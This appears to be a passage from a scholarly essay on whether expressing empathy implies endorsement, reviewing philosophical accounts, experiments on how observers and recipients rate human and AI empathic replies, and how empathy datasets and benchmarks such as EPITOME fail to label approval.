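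It also matters whose standards the listener uses. Smith's spectator asks what he himself would feel in the situation. A friend who does this and feels hurt has found such treatment hurtful by their own standards, and so agrees that the writer has good reason to be hurt if the sister did forget again. Another friend might imagine being the writer, with the writer's childhood and insecurities, and feel just as hurt. Like Linehan's validation by history, this explains the hurt but leaves open whether the events warrant it.

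### Fitting feelings and good ones

Even if a listener agrees with the appraisal, we still need to say what they have approved of. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish between an emotion that is fitting and one that is morally good to have. An emotion is fitting if it presents its object correctly, as fear does when there is danger. The fallacy is to infer that an emotion isn't fitting because it would be morally wrong to feel it. For example, a cruel joke may be funny even if laughing at it would be unkind.

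They make a similar point about prudence. Suppose you have a rich, generous friend who will stop sharing his wealth if he suspects you envy it. This gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable.

When Smith writes of approving a passion as suitable to its object, he means something close to fit. A listener who shares the writer's hurt and believes the story has accepted that the hurt is fitting, which is the third of the five claims a reply might affirm. The listener has not accepted that it is admirable to be so hurt, since a more forgiving person might have minded less.

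However, some emotions contain a moral judgment. To resent someone is to see them as having wronged you, so the writer's resentment is fitting only if the sister did something wrong. A listener who accepts that the resentment is fitting has endorsed a moral judgment of the sister, even if the listener thinks resentment is an ugly thing to feel. Sadness contains no such judgment, because people can be sad about events that are nobody's fault.

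### How observers judge an empathizer

In November 2017 the New York Times published a profile of Tony Hovater, an American white nationalist, that described his wedding registry and his taste in music. Readers complained that the journalist had humanized him and should have either stayed neutral or openly condemned him. *Evaluations of Empathizers Depend on the Target of Empathy* (Wang and Todd, 2020) begins with this reaction and reports seven experiments on how observers judge people who show empathy.

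In each experiment, American participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a conversation between two strangers. In most versions, a woman named Ann told another woman, Beth, about a recent experience, and Beth replied. Participants then rated Beth from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, which Wang and Todd combined into two scores. The first score averaged how much participants liked, respected and trusted Beth and wanted her as a friend. The second measured warmth, based on how understanding, kind, caring and cold she seemed.

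Ann's employer was usually either a children's hospital or Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. The empathic reply to her stress was "I feel for you", followed by a remark about putting oneself in her shoes. The neutral reply was "Okay, I see." The table gives the respect and liking scores.

| Experiment | Participants | What Ann disclosed | Respect and liking for Beth | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
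| 1 | 336 | Stress from her job | Hospital: 5.33 for empathy, 4.46 for a neutral reply. Supremacist group: 4.01 and 3.80 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 526 | Stress from her job | Pro-vaccination group: 5.11 for empathy, 3.69 for a neutral reply. Anti-vaccination group: 4.62 and 4.38 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 416 | Success in her job | Hospital: 5.24 for empathy, 3.36 for a neutral reply. Supremacist group: 3.58 and 4.12 | 0.18 |
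| 4 | 740 | Stress from her job | Hospital: 5.06 for empathy, 4.18 for a cheerful reply, 3.60 for a neutral one. Supremacist group: no reliable gain from empathy | 0.05 |
| 5 | 452 | Stress from her supremacist job | 3.58 for empathy, 4.81 for condemnation | d = 0.73 |
| 6 | 404 | The same, with male characters in half the stories | Higher for condemnation than for empathy, with no reliable difference by gender | 0.11 |
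| 7 | 468 | Stress from her supremacist job, or from cancer treatment | Job: 3.88 for empathy, 4.63 for condemnation. Cancer: 4.53 and 3.33 | 0.08 |

Except in Experiment 5, the effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains once other factors are set aside. Wang and Todd treat 0.02 as small. In Experiments 1 to 4, the effect size measures how much the benefit of empathy depended on who Ann was; in Experiment 6, how much the reply itself mattered; and in Experiment 7, how much the reply's effect depended on the source of her stress. Experiment 5 uses d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

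Beth gained respect by comforting a hospital worker but gained little or nothing by comforting a white supremacist. If observers simply heard comfort as approval of white supremacy, they should have respected her less for comforting the white supremacist than for replying "Okay, I see", but they never did in the experiments where Ann was under stress. Wang and Todd also ran a replication of the first experiment with 373 people and a longer dialogue. The averages followed the same pattern, but the dependence of respect on Ann's employer fell just short of statistical significance.

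Beth's score did fall when she shared Ann's pleasure at a well-attended event and a pay rise. But her reply in that experiment began with "Good for you!", and Wang and Todd acknowledge that participants may have taken this as approval of Ann's work. The reply combined empathy with something close to endorsement, so the experiment can't show which of them made participants respect Beth less.

When Beth either comforted Ann or condemned her by saying she was getting what she deserved, participants clearly preferred the condemnation. Yet in two of the three experiments that made this comparison for job stress, they rated the comforting Beth as warmer, and in the third they saw no difference in warmth. Wang and Todd suggest that people may judge someone's warmth by what that person is like to deal with, but may base respect and liking on what the person stands for.

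### Whether observers infer that the empathizer likes the person

Experiment 4 tested a possible explanation for these ratings, that the empathic reply led participants to infer that Beth liked Ann, and that this inference changed their respect for Beth. Participants judged whether Beth liked Ann, felt positive towards her and had an unfavourable opinion of her. Wang and Todd then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reply's effect on respect passed through the inference that Beth liked Ann.

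The estimated effect through this route was 1.05 when Ann worked for the hospital and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, when she worked for the supremacist group. Participants tended to infer from Beth's empathy that she liked the white supremacist, but this inference barely predicted how much they respected Beth. This result fits poorly with the social version of the view, which requires the inference to matter most when the observer disapproves of the person receiving empathy.

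Beth's friendliness may also explain the inference better than her empathy does. In one condition she said "Just stay positive!", which is friendly but shows no understanding of Ann's stress. In an exploratory comparison, participants were no more likely to think that Beth liked the white supremacist after the empathic reply than after this one.

The later experiments are inconclusive. Wang and Todd found an indirect effect of 0.64 on respect and liking when they pooled Experiments 5 to 7, but the estimate for Experiment 7 alone was in the opposite direction and not significant. They call this evidence weak and inconsistent, and they caution that all their mediation results are correlational. None of the three questions was about whether Beth agreed with Ann's politics.

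### When the stress came from cancer

Experiment 7 varied what Ann was upset about. She worked for the same supremacist group in both versions, but in one she was losing sleep over a delay to her event for the group, and in the other over a delay to her chemotherapy. Participants respected Beth more for condemning Ann than for comforting her when the event was delayed, but the reverse was true when the chemotherapy was delayed.

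Observers therefore don't treat empathy with a bad person as approval of everything about that person. They seem to consider what the feeling is about, as the appraisal argument predicts. Ann is stressed about the event because she wants a white supremacist gathering to succeed, so sharing that stress comes close to treating the delay as a misfortune. But sharing her stress about chemotherapy only requires thinking that untreated cancer is bad.

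The comparison has some weaknesses. Cancer is more serious than trouble with an event, as Wang and Todd note, and participants thought it was further outside Ann's control. The condemning reply is also much crueller when its target is ill. From the job version to the cancer version, the comforting Beth's score rose by 0.65 and the condemning Beth's fell by 1.30, so about two-thirds of the reversal came from participants turning against the condemnation.

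### How children judge an empathizer

Smith‐Flores, Bonamy and Powell (2025), in *Children's Evaluations of Empathizers*, tested 159 American children aged four to seven across two studies. In the first, 64 of 68 children said that a character who was happy about another child's good fortune was nicer than one who felt neither happy nor sad.

The second study included stories about wrongdoing. In one, Ana destroys a classmate's painting so that hers will be the best, and Madison is very happy that she did. On a four-point niceness scale, children gave an average of 2.31 to characters who shared a wrongdoer's happiness and 2.64 to characters who were sad about the wrongdoer's success (d = -0.34). When the goal was harmless, such as crossing the monkey bars, the happy character scored 3.85 and the sad one 2.18. The effect of wrongdoing was stronger among older children.

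The children still thought that a character who shared a wrongdoer's happiness had a closer relationship with the wrongdoer than one who was sad. Smith‐Flores and colleagues conclude that children see the empathizer as sharing the wrongdoer's goal, and therefore as endorsing it. This is the most direct support for the social version, but it concerns an unusual kind of empathy. The children are told that Madison is happy about the destruction of the painting, so they hardly need to infer that she approves of it. Comforting Ana when she was crying in the head teacher's office would be different, and the study did not test that.

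### The person who receives the comfort

None of these participants received the empathy they were judging. The adults read about Beth and Ann, and the children heard stories about Madison and Ana, so the results don't show whether a person in distress hears comfort as approval. Wang and Todd cite a 2014 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that did study recipients. Its participants wrote about a personal experience, such as unfair treatment by a boss, and thought more highly of a stranger if they believed the stranger had taken their perspective. This suggests that people like those who empathize with them, but not that they feel vindicated.

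Recipients might hear more approval in a sympathetic reply than observers do, or less. The writer of the sister message has a stake in the answer and, if Smith is right about resentment, wants an ally, so they have more reason than a bystander to hear "That must have hurt" as approval. But the writer also knows how much the message left out, and may doubt that the reply settles anything. Observers matter less in a private conversation with a dialogue system, unless the writer forwards the reply to others, such as a family group chat that includes the sister.

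### Which targets the view connects

The philosophical version connects affective empathy with endorsement only when the listener believes the writer's account and, by their own standards, feels the same emotion about the same thing. A friend who resents the sister in this way can't consistently say that the sister did nothing wrong. Even then, the friend has endorsed only the writer's reading of events, not the disclosure. Cognitive empathy remains separate from endorsement, because a listener can work out the writer's appraisal without adopting it.

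A dialogue system that replies "I'm sorry you're hurting" expresses sadness about the writer without implying anything about the sister. If it replies "I'm furious with her", it implies that she did something wrong, whether or not it feels anything. A developer who wants a system to express feeling without taking sides would therefore have to consider which feelings it expresses and what they are about.

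A system needs to take particular care when sharing a user's pleasure. In both Wang and Todd's experiments and the study of children, observers thought less of someone who was pleased about a success the observers disapproved of. If the writer later reported that the parents were now furious with the sister, "Good for you! You must be so relieved" would sound much more like approval than anything the system had said about the hurt.

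## Whether a dialogue system should express feeling

A dialogue system can answer the sister message without expressing feeling. "You felt overlooked again, and her silence has made it worse" shows understanding. The system could stop there or add "I'm so sorry" or "That makes me sad for you." Critics say the system has no sadness to report and cannot tell whether the writer's own feelings deserve encouragement. Defenders point out that many people find these replies comforting.

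### The case against soothing and amplifying

In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) respond to research on chatbots that try to change a user's emotions, for example by amplifying pride or calming anger. They object more to this use of empathy than to empathy itself. Painful emotions are often useful. Someone who is angry that their boss denied a colleague promotion because of her gender has noticed an injustice, and the anger may move them to complain. A chatbot that calms them down leaves the injustice in place and makes the complaint less likely. Curry and Cercas Curry call this an "emotional pacifier".

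Whether to soothe or amplify an emotion therefore depends on whether the emotion is good to have, and they list four ways it may not be.

| The emotion is | Curry and Cercas Curry's example | A version for the sister message |
|---|---|---|
| Unfitting | Fear where there is no danger | The writer is hurt at being forgotten, but the sister posted a card |
| Unreasonable | Fear of tsunamis because they cause genetic mutations | The sister did forget, but the writer's only evidence is a horoscope |
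| Imprudent | Anger shown to someone with a gun | The writer wants to make peace, and anger will prevent it |
| Morally bad | Schadenfreude, which presents another person's pain as laughable | The writer enjoys the sister's humiliation |

An emotion can pass one of these tests and fail another. Fear of tsunamis is fitting, because tsunamis are dangerous, but it is unreasonable in someone who fears them only because they think tsunamis cause mutations. Pleasant emotions can also fail, such as an uncle's pride in his nephew's maths results when the nephew cheated. A system therefore can't just amplify pleasant emotions and soothe the rest.

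A friend would also consider the person's character. They might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for themselves, or play down an arrogant person's pride even when it is warranted. Curry and Cercas Curry argue that conversational AI cannot make such judgments because it does not understand emotions. Nobody can hold a dialogue system accountable for wrongly calming someone, though a friend who did so would be morally responsible for what followed.

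The claim about ability is now more dated than the claim about responsibility. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, about 20,000 opening messages from emotional conversations and used a classifier to label the emotion in each reply. The replies matched the user's emotion 70.7% of the time. When the user was angry, however, the classifier labelled 57.6% of the replies as joyful and only 18.1% as angry. The classifier was right about 78% of the time on a small test set and may have mistaken encouragement for joy, but the result closely resembles the relentless cheering up that Curry and Cercas Curry complain about.

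Matching the user's emotion more often would not necessarily have been better, because a system that responds to unjustified anger with anger amplifies it. Whether anger is justified depends on what happened, and newer models still have only the writer's account of a quarrel, however well they interpret the message. A friend on the telephone also hears only one side, and we don't expect the friend to say nothing. The objection about responsibility remains, although the company that deploys a system could take responsibility for its replies, as it would for any other product.

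Withholding feeling also has consequences. A flat answer to someone whose father has just died could be hurtful, yet Curry and Cercas Curry treat a chatbot question's failure to have its intended emotional effect as ethically inconsequential. Their argument also applies more directly to changing a user's feelings than to expressing feeling. "Sleep on it before you ring her" may calm an angry user without expressing any feeling, and "I'm sorry to hear that" may leave the user just as angry.

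They allow an exception for psychotherapy and educational chatbots, where validating a user's emotions may serve the system's goal. They don't explain why the system's lack of understanding matters less there, and a therapy client has more to lose from a bad judgment than most users. The best defence is probably that these systems have a definite purpose. A tutoring program can judge a student's frustration by whether it is about to make the student give up. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, similarly argue that different applications need different sets of empathic capabilities. A general-purpose assistant that receives the sister message has no such purpose unless the writer says what they want.

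### Compassion without shared feeling

The psychologist Paul Bloom is against relying on shared feeling even between people. As Curry and Cercas Curry summarize his book *Against Empathy*, he thinks empathy is capricious and prejudiced, muddles our judgment, and often leads to cruelty. He recommends "rational compassion", a more distanced concern for other people's welfare. A friend with this kind of compassion would want things to go well for both the writer and the sister.

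A system that followed this advice would show understanding and concern but would not claim to share the hurt. It might reply, "You felt overlooked again, and now she won't speak to you. Would it help to work out what you could say to her?" The offer of help shows concern. If the system wrote "I care about you" instead, it would be claiming a motive it may not have, and much the same objection applies to claiming to be sad.

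Bloom distrusts empathy because he worries about what a feeling does to the judgment of the person who has it. This worry does not transfer easily to software, however. A system without feelings could write "I'm so sad for you" and still give fair advice about the sister, because it would have no sadness to bias it towards the writer.

Bloom has defended such expressions. He co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) with three other researchers, and the four had previously disagreed about whether to be for or against empathy. When they tested ChatGPT informally, it did not unfairly favour the people it expressed empathy for, and it cited norms of fairness as its reason. This is thin evidence, since a model trained on human writing could have learned to follow sympathetic words with partisan advice. Experiments on training models for warmth test the connection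 more directly. Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, for example by validating someone's desire to exploit the people close to them. They want expressions of empathy to come with moral discernment, and they leave open whether AI is capable of it. Their view on this point is close to that of Curry and Cercas Curry.

### How people rate AI replies

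The case for expressing feeling relies mainly on ratings. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the recent experiments, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) report that people rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones, but rate a reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. Even people who rate the AI replies higher tend to prefer human empathy.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compared a reply from GPT-4 with one from a person. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a crisis line in Toronto. The AI replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The gap was 0.83 points when participants did not know who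 had written each reply and 0.38 when they did. Calling the volunteers "expert" is generous, because there were only five of them and they were trained for telephone calls.

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) compares the averaging he sees in AI consolation to the wisdom of crowds. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton asked hundreds of people at a livestock fair to guess the weight of a cow, and the average came very close. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, so it would leave in place a habit most people share, such as taking a friend's side.

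The raters in these experiments were onlookers who did not need comfort themselves. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) put participants closer to the recipient's position in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and they always received the one they chose. They chose the human 57.1% of the time but rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. The scale covered how empathic the reply was and how comforted, validated and cared for it made them feel.

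Much of that lead came from the choice of human replies for comparison. In the first study, five undergraduate research assistants wrote 40 replies each. When Wenger and colleagues used a better set of human replies in their third study, including some by crisis responders, the AI's lead on feeling heard shrank to 0.21 points and people chose the human 62.1% of the time. The fourth study replaced the imagined situations with events from participants' own lives. Across all four studies, Wenger and colleagues conclude that people choose human empathy more often but feel more heard by the AI.

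### What people discount when they know the source

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply that they believed came from either a person or an AI. An AI wrote all the replies, to isolate the effect of the label. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that a person had used AI to help write the reply also rated it lower.

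One explanation, which Ong gave the Association for Psychological Science, is that empathy between people builds a relationship, so a friend who comforts you today is someone you can turn to later. It also takes the friend's time and attention, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing. But participants in the study by Wenger and colleagues thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had.

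In a further experiment, Rubin's team prompted the model to emphasize understanding, shared feeling or care. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that believing an AI had written a reply made almost no difference to how people rated replies that emphasized understanding, but it made them rate the other two kinds as less empathic. This is the clearest evidence that people respond differently to expressed understanding and expressed feeling. They seem willing to accept that a program has grasped their situation but not that it shares their sadness or cares about them. This is awkward for a system built on Bloom's advice, because users would discount its concern as well as any claim to share their feelings.

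Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found something similar when they asked people to rate advice for a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. Half of the texts came from people and half from GPT-4, and the researchers chose the ones earlier readers had found most human. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the AI's texts scored 4.17 out of 5 for detecting the friend's emotional state, against 3.50 for the human texts. They also scored higher for motivation to engage empathetically, but not for emotional empathy. Telling participants that an AI had written a text lowered its emotional empathy score from 3.41 to 3.08, regardless of who had written it.

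That last score came from asking whether the author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations". A participant could think that a text expressed plenty of feeling and still answer no, because a program has never been through a break-up. The score may measure what people believe about programs more than what they found in the text. In the first experiment, the label had no reliable effect on any score, but nearly a third of the people recruited failed to recall their instructions correctly, so many may not have noticed the label.

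Rubin and colleagues found that people also discount an AI's care. Festor and colleagues report no significant effect of the label on motivational empathy, but their result narrowly missed their strict threshold (p = 0.012 against 0.01), so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

### What the ratings leave out

None of these comparisons shows whether an AI's reply does more good with an expression of feeling than without one. Rubin's team tested only how much the AI label reduces the value of each kind of reply. A sentence such as "That makes me sad for you" could lose half its value when the reader knows an AI wrote it and still be worth including. It could also annoy the reader and spoil an otherwise good reply.

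Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured several qualities separately in their fourth experiment. The AI's lead over the crisis responders was largest for caring (3.24 against 2.69) and smaller for validation (3.54 against 3.24) and understanding (3.23 against 2.99). But their caring scale combined expressions of emotion with offers of support and comfort, so a practical offer of help could raise the score as much as "I'm heartbroken for you." Their validation scale included agreeing with the person, so telling someone they were right could earn a reply a high score.

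Wenger and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison. In their first two studies, some replies shared in the person's experience and others expressed warm concern. They treated the comparison between these replies as exploratory, and their main results combine the two kinds. Both kinds express feeling, so even a clear difference in results would not have shown what understanding achieves without it.

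### Whether comfort needs a feeling behind it

Inzlicht and colleagues ask how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and set aside whether AI can really empathize. They count it as a benefit if a reply leaves someone feeling understood and less alone. They compare this to caring about a character in a television drama while knowing that the character doesn't exist. They also insist that users must know they are talking to a program, because comfort that depends on believing otherwise would be manipulation.

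Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo and argues that even clear benefits may not justify using it. A sugar pill can relieve a patient's pain, but many people would still object to a doctor who prescribed it as medicine. The comparison is strongest when users misunderstand what they are getting. Participants in the study by Wenger and colleagues knew which replies came from an AI and still felt more heard by them, so at least some of the comfort remains when users know the source.

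The two sides may also have different benefits in mind. If the goal is to feel less miserable this evening, the source of the comfort matters only to the extent that it affects the feeling. But when a friend comforts the writer of the sister message, the writer also learns that somebody will be there at the next family dinner. A program can't provide that, and a writer who feels supported enough by it might not ring the friend. Ratings taken straight after a reply can't show whether this happens.

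### Whether "I'm so sorry" claims a feeling

When a dialogue system without emotions writes "I'm so sorry", the statement is false if the phrase reports an emotion, but merely polite if it is a convention. Shop assistants use the phrase as a convention when they say "I'm sorry, we've run out of bread", and customers don't consider it a lie if the assistant feels no sorrow.

The experiments count against treating every expression of feeling as a mere convention. The AI label lowered ratings for replies that emphasized shared feeling but hardly affected those that emphasized understanding. If readers took expressions of feeling purely as good manners, it shouldn't matter much who wrote them, so readers apparently expect the writer to feel something. Still, a convention can also depend on who follows it, just as an apology means little from someone who had nothing to do with the offence. Rubin's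 team also tested whole replies designed to emphasize sharing, which probably went well beyond a polite "I'm so sorry".

Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT wrote as though it resonated with their feelings while also stating that it could not share feelings as humans do. They wondered how much such disclaimers matter. A disclaimer after every sympathetic sentence would be tiresome, but a system could mostly avoid this by choosing phrases that don't need one. For example, it could say "I'm sorry that happened," as a polite stranger might. "My heart is breaking for you" is a much more specific claim, and a user who knows the system isn't heartbroken has little reason to be comforted by it.

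## What empathy datasets and benchmarks label

A developer who wants a system to show understanding without approving needs examples or ratings that distinguish the two. Researchers in natural language processing have published several empathy datasets since 2018, which developers use to train and test systems. Most record how the person in trouble feels, or how warmly and attentively someone answered. Few record whether the answer approved of what the person did, and some count approval under a label with another name.

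### EmpatheticDialogues

EmpatheticDialogues, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues published in 2019, is the most widely used of these datasets. According to *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025), a speaker receives an emotion word, writes about a time when they felt that way, and then tells the story to a listener who has seen neither the word nor the description. The dataset contains the conversation, the description and the emotion. The sister message might be labeled "sad", and that label would stay the same whether the listener replied "You were right to tell them" or "You owe her an apology", because nobody rated the reply.

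The design relies on listeners to respond with empathy when someone tells them an emotional story. Many presumably did, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, also teaches it whatever else the listeners did.

Sesagiri Raamkumar and Yang (2022), in *Empathetic Conversational Systems*, found that most studies of such systems centred on this dataset. In 23 of the studies they reviewed, the system began by sorting the user's message into an emotion class. The dataset has 32 classes, and none of the studies had checked whether that was too many or too few. Recognising that the writer is sad is a first step in cognitive empathy, but it leaves out the sister, the birthday and the debt. The review also describes "compassionate empathy" as giving socially desirable responses to other people's feelings. Taking a friend's side is often socially desirable, so a system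 could meet that description by endorsing the user's view.

### Labels for what the listener does

In 2020 Anuradha Welivita and Pearl Pu labelled the listeners' behaviour in EmpatheticDialogues, sorting sentences into nine "empathic intents", including "agreeing". In the version that Lahnala and colleagues used, 32.5% of the sentences were questioning, 20.6% acknowledging, 14.7% neutral and 13.0% agreeing. Sympathizing, encouraging and consoling together made up 12.4%, slightly less than agreeing alone. Suggesting and wishing made up the rest. These shares are approximate because a classifier trained on human annotations assigned some of the labels.

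The 13% doesn't measure how often listeners approved of someone's conduct. Many of the stories are happy or harmless, and a listener who replies "Yes, that's the best feeling" to a story about a holiday has agreed without judging anything that people would dispute. "You did the right thing" does express approval, but it might be labelled as encouraging instead. A developer could still use the agreement label to filter out agreeing sentences or check how often a trained model produces them. But the scheme lists agreement among the empathic intents, and so treats it as one way of being empathic.

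Ekaterina Svikhnushina and colleagues (2022) labelled the questions in the same conversations in more detail. Their twelve intents include "moralize speaker" and "pass judgement" alongside "sympathize" and "express concern". Most readers would hear a verdict in the question "Didn't you promise her you'd keep it secret?", and an annotator using this scheme can label it "pass judgement".

ESConv, a dataset of emotional support conversations that Siyang Liu and colleagues published in 2021, labels the supporter's messages with eight strategies: questions, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, information, and others. Restatement and reflection of feelings show understanding. Affirmation and reassurance would probably include both "You were right to tell your parents," which endorses the disclosure, and "You've got through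 worse with her, and you'll get through this," which praises the writer's resilience without judging the disclosure. Training a system to affirm more often could therefore produce either kind of sentence.

In 2022 Welivita and Pu published a dataset of replies from mental health forums on Reddit, in which experts labelled each sentence with one of fourteen counsellor behaviours. Nine of these fit motivational interviewing, including affirming, supporting and reflecting, while the other five, including warning and confronting, go against it. An annotator would probably label "You were right to tell your parents" as affirming or supporting, and "That was unfair to your sister" as confronting. A strict annotator might object to calling the first sentence affirming, because SAMHSA advises that affirmations should recognise effort rather than pass judgement. Even so, a developer who kept only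 the sentences that fit motivational interviewing would probably remove honest disagreement along with rudeness.

### EPITOME

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) rated replies directly. Their framework, EPITOME, scores each reply on three scales as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). They illustrate the levels with replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

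| Scale | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences the person has not mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

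Emotional reactions express feeling, and interpretations express understanding. Sharma and colleagues count explorations as cognitive too, because the person replying is trying to understand more. A reply that contains only advice, facts or abuse scores 0 on every scale.

Eight crowdworkers, trained by telephone and with practice posts, rated 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer support platform. Their average agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, which is good for a subject this hard to define. Only 6% of the replies contained a strong emotional reaction, while 26% contained a strong interpretation and 15% a strong exploration.

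A reply can also count as a strong interpretation if it describes a similar experience, such as "My sister forgot my birthday too, and I was crushed." That makes sense for peer supporters, but a dialogue system could get the same score by making up the experience.

### Two replies to the sister message

To see whether EPITOME distinguishes approval from empathy, suppose two replies to the sister message share these sentences: "I feel so sad for you. It must have seemed as though you don't matter to her. Are you feeling shut out now?" One reply adds "You were right to tell your parents," and the other adds "It wasn't fair to her to tell your parents." The scores below follow EPITOME's published definitions and cover both full replies and each added verdict on its own.

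| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sentences and "You were right to tell your parents." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Shared sentences and "It wasn't fair to her to tell your parents." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Only "You were right to tell your parents." | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Only "It wasn't fair to her to tell your parents." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

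The two full replies get the same score on every scale, although they would leave the writer with opposite ideas about who should apologise. The scores match because the shared sentences already earn full marks and none of the scales rates the verdict.

Replies that give only a verdict show one way approval might affect an EPITOME score. A weak emotional reaction, such as "Everything will be fine", hints at warmth without naming a feeling. A rater could hear similar warmth in "You were right" and give it a point. If raters score approval and disapproval differently, they will therefore probably give approval the extra point and record it as an emotional reaction.

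Replies that only express approval score low on EPITOME, which is an advantage over a single empathy rating. But a developer who picks replies by their EPITOME total has no reason to prefer an empathetic reply without approval over the same reply with approval added.

Leaving approval unlabelled could also distort what researchers learn from the empathy scores. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on the ratings and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife interactions. People in distress gave 45% more likes to replies with strong expressions of empathy than to replies with none, and they were 79% more likely to follow a supporter after an empathic exchange. If warm replies also tend to take the person's side, some of those likes may have been for the approval rather than the empathy, and researchers can't tell which from this data.

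The classifier depended little on the original post. When the researchers retrained it on the replies alone, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on every scale. Another measure, which gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, fell by up to eight points, so the post did help with some cases. But a classifier that mostly recognises the wording of empathic replies isn't a reliable way to check whether "you don't matter to her" is a good guess about the post's writer, and it is even less reliable for judging whether the writer deserves approval.

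### News essays and condolences

In 2018, Sven Buechel and colleagues asked people to read upsetting news articles, report their own feelings on a scale by Daniel Batson, and then write a short essay about the article. The scale gives separate scores for empathic concern and personal distress, as does the affective half of Davis's index, but it measures a reaction to one article rather than a lasting trait.

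Of the resources described here, these essays come closest to measuring affective empathy itself, because the scores come from the people who had the feelings. This reliance on self-reports makes them awkward to use for dialogue systems. A model trained on them learns to predict from an essay how much concern its writer reported, but if the writer is another model, there may be no concern to predict. The essays also aren't replies to anyone, and endorsement is rarely at issue, since a reader can feel deeply for an earthquake victim without agreeing or disagreeing with anything the victim did.

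The Condolence dataset, which Naitian Zhou and David Jurgens published in 2020, contains about a thousand expressions of condolence from Reddit. Two trained annotators gave each one a single empathy rating from 1 to 5, based on how far the responder's view of the situation aligned with the speaker's. They considered six kinds of appraisal: how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it would take, how much control anyone had over it, who was responsible for it, how much attention it demanded, and how certain it was.

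Agreement can enter the rating through the appraisal of responsibility. The writer of the sister message evidently holds the sister responsible for the quarrel. A reply that also blames her aligns with that appraisal, while one that traces her silence to the broken promise doesn't. Annotators who applied the criterion literally would rate the approving reply higher, so the scale could distinguish the two replies, but it would be counting agreement as empathy.

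On a more generous reading, a reply aligns if it shows that the responder understood the speaker's appraisal. "You feel she started this" would qualify without blaming anyone. The argument from appraisal has the same ambiguity, since "taking up" an appraisal could mean imagining it or believing it. One number for all six appraisals can't show which reading an annotator used. This may rarely matter in the data itself, since people offering condolences don't usually dispute who was at fault for the death, but it would matter if a developer used a model trained on condolences to score replies about family quarrels.

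### Resources from 2026

Newer resources tend to cover whole conversations and to use a language model as the judge. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,114 counselling conversations for *EmoTrace* by having GPT-4.1-mini play both client and counsellor. They wanted to address a weakness in earlier artificial datasets, whose clients had steady emotions and readily accepted whatever the counsellor suggested. Those earlier datasets would include few clients who keep demanding to hear that they were right, so they would give a model little training in declining to say so.

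Two judge models scored 100 conversations from this dataset and 100 from each of four others. One set of scales included a single score for "quality of empathy", on which this dataset averaged 4.49 out of 5 and the next-highest dataset averaged 4.11. Another set, taken from the earlier PsyDT project, had separate scores for emotional and cognitive empathy, each from 0 to 3.

| Dataset | Emotional empathy | Cognitive empathy |
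|---|---|---|
| CpsyCounD | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| SMILECHAT | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| DeepWell-Adol | 2.43 | 2.64 |
| PsyDTCorpus | 2.80 | 2.77 |
| EmoTrace-D | 2.85 | 2.78 |

The five datasets rank in the same order on both scales. The better datasets may be better at both, or the judges may have formed one overall impression and used it twice. Five averages are too few to tell which, but they show that reporting two scores doesn't guarantee two independent measurements. Neither set of scales scores approval of the client's conduct.

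Pang and colleagues' multilingual corpus has only a yes-or-no label for validation, and their broader definition covers actions as well as feelings. Training a model on this label therefore wouldn't teach it to distinguish "It makes sense that you told your parents" from "It makes sense that you're hurt."

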